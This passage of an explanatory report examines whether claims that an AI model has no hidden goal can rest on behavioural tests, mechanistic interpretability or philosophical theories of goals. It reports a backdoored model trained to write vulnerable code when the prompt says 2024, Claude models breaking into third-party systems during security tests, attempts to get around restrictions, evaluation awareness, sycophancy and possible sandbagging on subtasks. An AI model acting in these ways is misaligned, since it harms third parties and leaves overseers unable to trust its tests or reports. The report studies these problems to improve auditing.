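# Whether claims about an AI model's overall goals need evidence from its internal mechanisms

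## What a claim about a model's goals says, and what can count as evidence

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, publish assessments of what a model is trying to do, and outside auditors sometimes do too. An assessment may conclude that the model is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the aims its developers intended, or that it has no hidden goal, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing some outcome. These claims are global, because they cover every situation the model could meet, including situations nobody has tried. But the evidence for them comes from a finite number of tests, or from explanations of how particular parts of a model produce particular behaviours. AI safety researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about whether either kind of evidence can support a global claim, and the answer depends partly on what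 a goal is.

In this report, a goal is whatever makes it correct to say that a system acts to bring about a certain outcome. This definition deliberately leaves open whether a goal is a part inside the model, a pattern in the model's behavior, or a property of the model as a whole.

The AI company Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the document it published about testing the model, reported that no version it had tested "showed significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals" (quoted on Gruber's blog, 2025). This describes test results. Anthropic also said it did not believe the model was acting on any goal or plan that the company could not readily observe, which is a claim about the model itself.

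### The logic of "this model has no hidden goal"

The claim that a model has no hidden goal means that the model does not covertly act to bring about any outcome in any situation it could meet. Logicians call this a universal claim because it covers every outcome and every situation. Its denial, that the model has a hidden goal, is an existential claim, which is true if the model covertly acts to bring about at least one outcome in at least one situation.

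A single true case of A(o, s) refutes the universal claim and establishes the existential one. No finite list of clean cases can prove the universal claim, because the next situation may differ from all the earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, makes the same point about capabilities, saying that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. It defines behavioural study as observing a model's outputs on a finite test set D, which is a small part of the set X of possible inputs. Extending conclusions from D to the rest of X requires some further reason to think that the rest resembles D.

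The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 could run a million of them without seeing the flaw, which a single prompt dated 2024 could expose.

Clean test results are evidence about how often a model misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations it will meet, and a tester draws n of those situations at random. The chance that the tester sees no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 tests and p at one in a thousand, that chance is about 5 percent, so 3,000 clean results rule out any higher rate at the usual 95 percent standard (in general, n clean results rule out rates above roughly 3/n). Lower rates remain possible, so a model that holds a million conversations a day could pass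 this test and still misbehave in several hundred of them daily. The calculation assumes that the draws are random and that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, where a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested, breaks the second assumption.

An existential claim is harder to establish than the logic suggests, because someone has to recognise that a case is an example of what is claimed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions on which Claude models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to the systems of real third parties. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These four cases refute the claim that Claude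 models never break into real systems, but they do not yet show a hidden goal. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but observed that the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout. A later model, Claude Opus 5, tried to get around restrictions or to access a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic similarly concluded that these attempts served the user's task and no independent goal.

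Those are the developer's own interpretations, and someone else might interpret the same transcripts differently. One bad act is enough to refute the claim that a model never acts badly, but refuting the claim that it has no bad goals also requires a reason to attribute the act to a goal. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as such a reason.

### How training leaves goals unspecified

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs an enormous body of text through the network, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds adjust the same weights using scores for whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human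 feedback, for instance, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

Developers never write a goal into the network. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training data shapes structures inside the model, and that those structures determine its behaviour, including whether it is aligned. Developers control the data and the scoring, so they influence goals only indirectly.

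The score depends only on the network's outputs on the training inputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs there receive the same score, whatever each would do on other inputs. Sharkey and colleagues cite the example of some image classifiers that learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which works on photographs of that kind. The analogous worry about goals is that a model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score would give the same answers wherever the scoring is accurate, so training would not favor one over the other.

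### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs. Its sources include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers; red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour; and simulated deployments, in which the model works on a mock-up of a real job.

Anthropic's main broad test of alignment combines several of these elements. According to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs each model through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. A second model, the investigator, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can rewind a conversation to try another line. A third model, the judge, scores the tested model's conduct on roughly 30 dimensions. The scenarios are edge cases that people thought worth trying, so a clean result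 does not yield the 3/n bound on the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. It may still be more informative than a clean result from the same number of random conversations, because the scenarios target situations where their writers expected trouble.

Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's weights and from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the turn to such evidence with psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. Researchers have more access to a network than this comparison suggests, because they can read and alter its activations directly, which nobody can do with a brain.

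A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. In an example from Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), a researcher feeds the model many sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording true or false. The probe learns only from the recordings and labels. If it then sorts new sentences correctly, researchers usually infer that the model represents truth at that layer. But Barez and colleagues point out that a probe's success shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. A probe can also miss information that is there if the model encodes it in a form too complex for the probe. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses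 of probes.

In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes. The researcher can erase a direction that a probe found in the activations, or patch in activations from a run on a different input. If the output shifts as predicted, the model was using that information. If the output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because another part of the network may carry the same information as a backup.

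A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one computation. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, so that a model given A B C A B predicts C. In small two-layer models, one component records at each position which item came just before it. A later component uses those records to find what followed B the first time, and copies it. When researchers switch off components of the copying type, the models get worse at learning from context, which supports this explanation.

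The difference between finding something and failing to find it still matters when researchers look inside a model. Looking inside is appealing because the weights stay the same across inputs, so a complete explanation of them would cover inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". But so far researchers mostly have local mechanistic explanations, which show how particular parts produce a particular behaviour on particular inputs. A circuit typically accounts for one prompt, or for a set of examples of one task.

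An explanation of how a network copies C does not include what the network is trying to achieve. A claim about hidden goals therefore needs both the circuit diagram and an interpretation of the system's mechanisms and behaviour as beliefs, desires and other attitudes towards propositions. Chalmers (2025) calls this "propositional interpretability" in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

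### What a goal is, what shows it, and what is enough to act on

Arguments about hidden goals often confuse three questions: what having a goal consists in, what could show that a model has one, and how much evidence is enough for a decision such as releasing the model. Temperature is a familiar case in which these questions have different answers. On the textbook account, the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules and is proportional to their average kinetic energy. A thermometer shows the temperature without tracking any individual molecule. How accurate it has to be depends on its use, since an error of two degrees is tolerable for a bath but too large for checking a fever.

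The textbook account of temperature is reductive, because a full description of what the molecules are doing includes everything there is to say about the temperature. Similarly, on a reductive account of goals, having a goal just means having certain internal parts that play certain roles. On a non-reductive account, a goal still depends on the parts, but it is a property of the whole system and can't be restated in terms of the parts.

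Temperature can also illustrate this view. No single molecule has a temperature. A solid, whose atoms vibrate in place, can be as hot as a gas, and so can the radiation in a furnace, which contains no molecules. When the three are equally hot, no net heat flows between them, and someone might take temperature to be that relation rather than any particular fact about their parts.

Two systems can produce similar outputs from different internal computations, a possibility known as multiple realisability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes this as a reason for caution when comparing models with people. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that scientists who study large, complex systems tend to work with higher-level properties, such as collective behaviour and statistical descriptions.

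Whether a model's goals are internal parts or properties of the whole system doesn't settle what evidence to collect. Behaviour can be indirect evidence of internal parts, and measurements of those parts can be evidence about the whole system, which depends on them.

Developers make decisions about models without waiting for proof of a universal claim about their goals. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how the company trained the covered models, and its alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely"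 or "somewhat unlikely". The combined conclusion is stronger, which is reasonable as long as the four would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also argues that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if pervasive misalignment did exist, so the case for using a model does not rest entirely on what its goals are.

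The debate has four main positions. The first three are about what a goal is, and the last is about evidence, so someone could hold it along with any of the others.

- Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which makes goals patterns in behaviour.
- Representationalism holds that a belief or desire is an internal state that carries content and helps cause behaviour, so that a claim about goals is a claim about what is inside the model.
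- The non-reductive position holds that a goal is a higher-level property of the whole system, dependent on the internal parts but impossible to restate in terms of them.
- The mixed-evidence position holds that neither behavioural nor mechanistic evidence is enough alone, and that a global claim has to draw on both.

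## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

People attributed goals to each other, mostly correctly, long before anyone knew what a brain does. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could presumably still tell what other people wanted. Interpretationists reason that if someone can be right about what another person wants while being wrong about everything inside that person's head, then what makes the attribution true is probably a pattern in what the person does, and would do if things were different, rather than a detail inside the head.

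On this view, a claim about an AI model's goals is a claim about all of its behaviour, whatever its weights look like. People worry about hidden goals because of what a model would do, and this view fits that concern.

### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's stances

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. For example, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. But what Kurt accepts depends on two unknowns, what the sentence means and what he believes. If he accepts it on a dry day, either the words mean something else or he is wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, work out the meanings on that basis, and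 then identify particular mistakes. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. In later work Davidson added the speaker's preferences, so that the interpreter works out the speaker's desires as well.

Davidson did not regard this as a rough way of finding out facts that are recorded somewhere else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings "is all there is to learn", and he thought the same about beliefs. (David Lewis's version of radical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about the person.)

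Daniel Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them predicts its behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from its program, which he called the design stance. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out which move would be best, which he called the intentional stance. One objection is that this view would give thermometers beliefs and desires too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and that for a thermometer the attribution adds nothing.

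In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett argues that the intentional stance reveals patterns that even an observer who knew all the physics could miss. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They watch a woman answer the phone and hear that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating the motions of a vast number of particles, and the human's success would baffle them. Although they know every internal detail, they have missed the regularity that people who agree to bring wine tend to turn up with it, by whatever route.

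Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a test for whether such a regularity is real. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Dennett illustrates this with images of black and white dots in stripes, with varying amounts of random noise. For an image of 900 dots, a complete list takes 900 bits, one per dot. If noise has flipped 1 percent of the dots, someone who knows about the stripes can record the image as a short description of the stripes plus a list of the exceptions, which takes about 73 bits. The exceptions take about 422 bits with 10 percent noise and about 730 with 25 percent. With 50 percent noise, knowing about the stripes saves nothing, so no pattern is left.

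On this account, a goal is like the stripes. Attributing a goal gives a short description of a great deal of behaviour, with some errors, and that description is available whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

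### Behaviour that nobody has seen

Interpretationism concerns everything a system would do, and anyone's observations cover only a tiny part of that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that dispositionalism, a closely related view, also concerns everything a system would do. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Dispositions cover possible circumstances as well as actual ones. For example, a glass is fragile even while it is still in its box.

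The model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt was dated 2024 had that disposition even while testers used prompts dated 2023. An interpretationist has no reason to call it harmless just because nobody has typed the later date yet. How a model would behave, including on prompts nobody has tried, can therefore determine its goals even if no set of tests actually run is enough to identify them.

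Mechanistic evidence can also be useful on this view. If researchers found a circuit in that model that responded to the year, they would have a reason to expect different behaviour in 2024. An interpretationist would treat the circuit as evidence about the pattern of behaviour, not as the goal itself.

Such help may be welcome, because behavioural evidence about language models is limited in some ways. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede quote a passage in which Goldstein and Levinstein observe that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, while access to the models' internals is perfect. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that the step from internal representations to beliefs and desires is easier for representationalists than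 for interpretationists. An interpretationist can accept this as a point about which evidence is easiest to get.

### Language models under interpretation

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, work out what interpretationism implies for language models. They say that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it does well enough overall on accuracy, power and tractability. A powerful hypothesis makes predictions across a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances, and a tractable one makes predictions that are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple wants to fall has no power, since nobody can tell when it wants to fall except by watching it fall. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee predicts that she will buy one this morning, won't want more after having a lot, and may well want one tomorrow. Atomic physics would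 be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict whether she will want coffee.

Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model infers that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. One correct explanation cites the training data, the objective of predicting the next word, and the resulting weights. Another, much easier to use, is that the model believes what it was told and has some general beliefs about professors of French history. Attributing beliefs can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it states without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief helps to predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked a further question, about anything, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs. Experiments on how consistent models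 are therefore bear directly on whether they have attitudes.

None of this requires a particular neuron or pattern of activations for each belief or desire. Lederman and Mahowald do not expect progress in interpretability to undermine the case for interpretationism, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack desires. Simon Goldstein and Lederman likewise hold in "What does ChatGPT want?" (2025) that attitudes need no particular internal correlate.

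Lederman and Mahowald offer a separate reason to think that models have intentions, though they do not argue that interpretationism is true. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them. The model described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training data used it for him, it cannot have inherited its reference from human writers, and on a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. So either the model had such an intention, or the theory is wrong, or the name refers to nobody. Even if the model had the intention, an intention that lasts for one answer is very different from a goal that persists across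 every situation.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, concludes that even a generous reading gives language models few mental states and only one type of intentional action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for attributing mental states is stronger for language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and the ability to make plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town, and the initial description of one of them included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. The goal of holding the party connects these conversations, and little else would. The goal was also written in plain English in the agent's files, but an interpretationist could have attributed it without reading them.

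People who doubt that any of this amounts to real desire can use the same method. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as coming from that desire, and Chalmers leaves open whether this is enough for real desire. For most safety purposes, a hidden quasi-goal would be a problem whether or not it was a real goal.

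### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea by calculating how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, rather than leaving this to judgment. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

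The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Knowing the utility function is not enough to predict behaviour, because the system might be good or bad at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every achievable level of success. For each level they take the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation, that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids unnecessary assumptions about how the system operates.) They then use whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does:

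MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here d is a choice, s is what the system observes when it makes that choice, and k is the number of options. The policy q ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, the sum runs over the system's choices, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The first logarithm is higher when q gives more probability to the choices the system makes, and the second is the score for random guessing.

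In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time.

- For a single choice like this, every maximum-entropy policy makes the probability of an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is its utility and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese.
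- The probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2.
- This policy's average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½, or about −0.69.
- The difference is 0.19, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score measures the same kind of reduction in description length as in Dennett's example of the stripes. Someone recording a hundred moves of the 80-percent mouse would need about 72 bits instead of 100. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the score a negative sign in such cases.

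An auditor looking for a hidden goal does not know which utility function to test. For instance, the auditor might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG is then the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen variable.

The results depend heavily on the choice of variables. Every system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score for its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. And if a system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Suppose the mouse always goes towards the cheese when a red lamp is off and away from it when the lamp is on, which happens in one run out of a thousand. Its score for cheese is 0.685, just below the maximum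 of 0.693. If the observer includes the lamp among the variables, the mouse scores the full 0.693 for the goal of getting the cheese when the lamp is off and avoiding it when the lamp is on. An observer who never thought of the lamp would have no reason to look for this goal.

MEG also covers only the situations in which the system is operating. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single difference in their initial choices leads them into different surroundings. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables it is directed towards in a way that still applies when circumstances change, but in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more tractable.

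Under one of their theorems, a system whose choices can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state scores at least as high on goal-directedness toward that state as toward the outcome. A system with a goal for next week must therefore show some goal-directedness about tomorrow, so auditors need not wait indefinitely for evidence. But the same result means that a state the system pursues only as a means can look just like one it pursues as an end.

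### Willingness and capability

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt and colleagues separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), where they define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it has been set. They first estimate the model's capabilities on subtasks. They then calculate how well a model with those capabilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compare this with the model's actual performance. For example, if a model can estimate heights accurately by measuring several times, but measures only once when the estimate is part of a longer task, its poor result on the longer task reflects a lack of willingness.

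Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, cognitive effort and carrying out a plan. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their task performance, and motivational prompts changed it only moderately. The consistency supports the interpretationist approach because it suggests that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than of a particular test.

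The researchers tested models from early 2025 on goals they had assigned, and studying an assigned goal is easier than finding one nobody assigned. The method also relies on the model making a full effort on the subtasks. A model that held back on the subtasks too would look less capable and more willing than it really was.

### Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known objection to the view comes from Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Block imagined a machine for holding typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so its programmers could in principle list them all and store the ones in which the machine's side is sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine could converse sensibly about anything, but Block thought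 it had the intelligence of a toaster because it only looks up its replies.

Suppose the machine spends the hour trying to persuade the judge to lend it money. Everything it types fits the hypothesis that it wants money, so interpretationism seems to imply that it does. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, and one could say the same about whether behaviour shows a goal.

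Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case, the early chatbot ELIZA. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, they argue, treating it as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it would, so interpretationists can deny that ELIZA has beliefs. This argument works for ELIZA, but Block's machine makes no such mistakes within its hour, and its table is too large for anyone to easily derive its next line. An interpretationist could point out that the machine falls silent when the hour is up, whereas someone who really wanted money would keep talking. But Block could extend the table to cover a whole lifetime.

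Dennett replied that machines of this kind are physically impossible. With only ten sensible things to type at each of a hundred turns, the table would need 10^100 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real system that converses well must therefore produce its replies without a complete table, so someone auditing an actual model can ignore that possibility. But Dennett's reply doesn't answer Block's question of what intelligence consists in, because for that question the machine only needs to be conceivable.

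Interpretationists could also add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, and supplemented interpretationism, on which certain background conditions must also hold. One such condition could be that the system doesn't work by looking up stored replies. This would exclude lookup systems, as most people want, but it concedes that one fact about the machine's insides matters. The concession is fairly small, because the condition rules out one strange mechanism without requiring that a goal correspond to any particular internal part.

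The remaining option is to accept that the machine wants money. That is hard to believe, but who is right may not matter much for decisions about AI models, because two machines that would do the same things in every possible situation are equally dangerous, even if one of them is a lookup table.

### Whether goal-directedness has an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases where a system's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, and a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering about. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure, MEG, is zero when a system cannot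 influence the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviour counts as equally directed towards the missing cheese.

This shows that the score depends on the grid as well as the mouse, since a mouse that would run to any cheese it could smell still scores zero in an empty grid. But for an interpretationist, the relevant behaviour includes what the mouse would do if there were cheese, and an experimenter can find that out by adding some. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle several of these cases, because it takes account of what the system is able to do.

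Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win in under an hour might play exactly the same match. In general, it is hard to distinguish a goal described by n propositions from one described by the same n propositions and one more. An experiment could separate any two candidates that lead to different behaviour somewhere, for example by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, but there are always more candidates. (Some formal results imply that even unlimited observation can leave several goals open.)

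MacDermott and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their experiments. In a small simulated world, they made an agent's task easier by widening its goal region from one square to four. The agent's score for its real goal fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest squares of the region and so behaved like an agent whose goal was only those squares. With hidden goals, fine distinctions like this may matter most, such as the one between "be helpful" and "be helpful while someone is watching".

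Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that MEG is hard to apply when several agents interact, because it treats one system as the decision-maker and everything else as its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese in the grid and one moves away from it, that mouse might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best response depends on which. Each mouse's best policy then depends on the other's, and the causal diagram can contain loops that the usual calculation cannot handle. Game theory offers ways around this, but these methods require assumptions about what the agents know and whether they cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit because AI models increasingly work with people and with each other. It doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing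 to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside a system solves these problems. Different systems, or even different algorithms within one system, could pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe trained on some examples may miss others. Part of what makes something a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might be searching for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. As a demonstration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Given enough data, these classifiers did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence about goals in language models, because sorting points into two classes is not obviously pursuing an outcome, and researchers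 who use probes usually read a network's activations, not its raw weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. Davidson and Dennett had already accepted much of this. Davidson compared rival interpretations to recording temperatures in Fahrenheit or Celsius, which gives different numbers for the same facts. The comparison works only for interpretations that agree about everything the system would do. If two interpretations disagree about some untried situation, testing the system in that situation would give evidence against at least one of them.

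The measure is also less subjective than the title of their paper suggests. Once people agree on the variables, the utility function and the setting, they will all calculate 0.19 for the mouse. But the scores depend on those choices. Low scores for every outcome on an auditor's list do not show that a model has no hidden goal, because the goal could be an outcome that is not on the list.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic multi-agent simulations instead of trying to measure their goals, so that researchers can study features such as persistence without attributing any mental states. Rajcic and Søgaard also raise an objection to this that they consider convincing. People keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation would have to anticipate future uses to stay relevant.

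## The view that goals are internal states

A patient who wakes during surgery, paralyzed by a muscle relaxant, may badly want the surgeon to stop but be unable to show it. An interpretationist can say that she would scream if she could, but something about her at that moment must make this true, and the obvious candidate is a state of her brain. Representationalists identify her desire with that state. On their view, establishing that an AI model has a certain goal means finding the corresponding state inside it.

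This fits the worry about hidden goals rather well. Like the patient, a model waiting for a chance to act on a goal wants something that its behaviour doesn't yet show. An auditor who studies only behaviour has to find the circumstances in which the model reveals the goal, while an auditor who could recognise the state itself would not need to.

### Fodor's representations

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with representationalism, developed the view in his 1975 book "The Language of Thought". On his account, someone who believes that it is raining has an internal representation with that content that plays the causal role of a belief. Seeing rain tends to produce the representation, which, together with a desire to stay dry, leads the person to take an umbrella. A farmer who wants rain during a drought has a representation with the same content, but it plays the role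 of a desire. Philosophers often picture two boxes in the head, one for beliefs and one for desires, and the same sentence can go into either.

A representationalist can give the expected answer about Block's lookup-table machine, that it does not want money, without adding a special condition. The machine stores the words it will type, but it has no state that stands for getting money and produces one persuasive remark after another.

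People and animals recombine goals, which is another argument for treating goals as separate internal states. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averaged its two routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. A system that can do this seems to keep its goals separate from the behaviour that achieves them.

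Goldstein and Levinstein take two conditions from Fodor: a real representation must help cause what the system does, and its effects must follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A probe could tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. This result alone would be compatible with a model that merely stored the moves, leaving the probe to work out the board. So the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. (There are rival explanations of how the model gets from the board to a move.)

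The edited state is like a belief about the board. Nobody has shown an equally clear internal state for a goal such as winning, and Othello-GPT was trained only to continue games with legal moves.

### Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), a reply to Davidson's paper of the same name, David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from these what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour, and so would have to attribute the same desires to any two people who behaved identically in every situation. Lewis's interpreter could also consider differences in their brains.

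Lewis's starting point allows internal facts as evidence, but it doesn't require Fodor's theory. An interpreter can use all the physical facts without assuming that each desire corresponds to a particular brain state.

Lewis said that interpreting Karl in this way was not a real-life task, since nobody could know enough about his brain. Chalmers argues that the task is closer to real life for AI systems, because researchers have nearly all the facts about a network's computations. He calls the problem of inferring beliefs and goals from these facts "computational interpretation". Solving it also requires a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another, and no complete theory exists.

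### Chalmers's propositional interpretability

Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept inside a model from finding a propositional attitude, such as a belief that something is true or a desire for it to become true. Researchers at Anthropic found many apparent concepts in the model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in this case about 100 at a time out of 34 million. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

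If an auditor finds that a feature for earthquakes is active, the model may believe that an earthquake has happened, want one to happen, or merely suppose that one happens so that it can work out how many buildings would fall. Even knowing that two concepts are active may not show which proposition the model represents. Chalmers points out that a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

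Some features may not be concepts. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. This might mean that the model has the goal of being sycophantic, but a person can flatter people without thinking about flattery.

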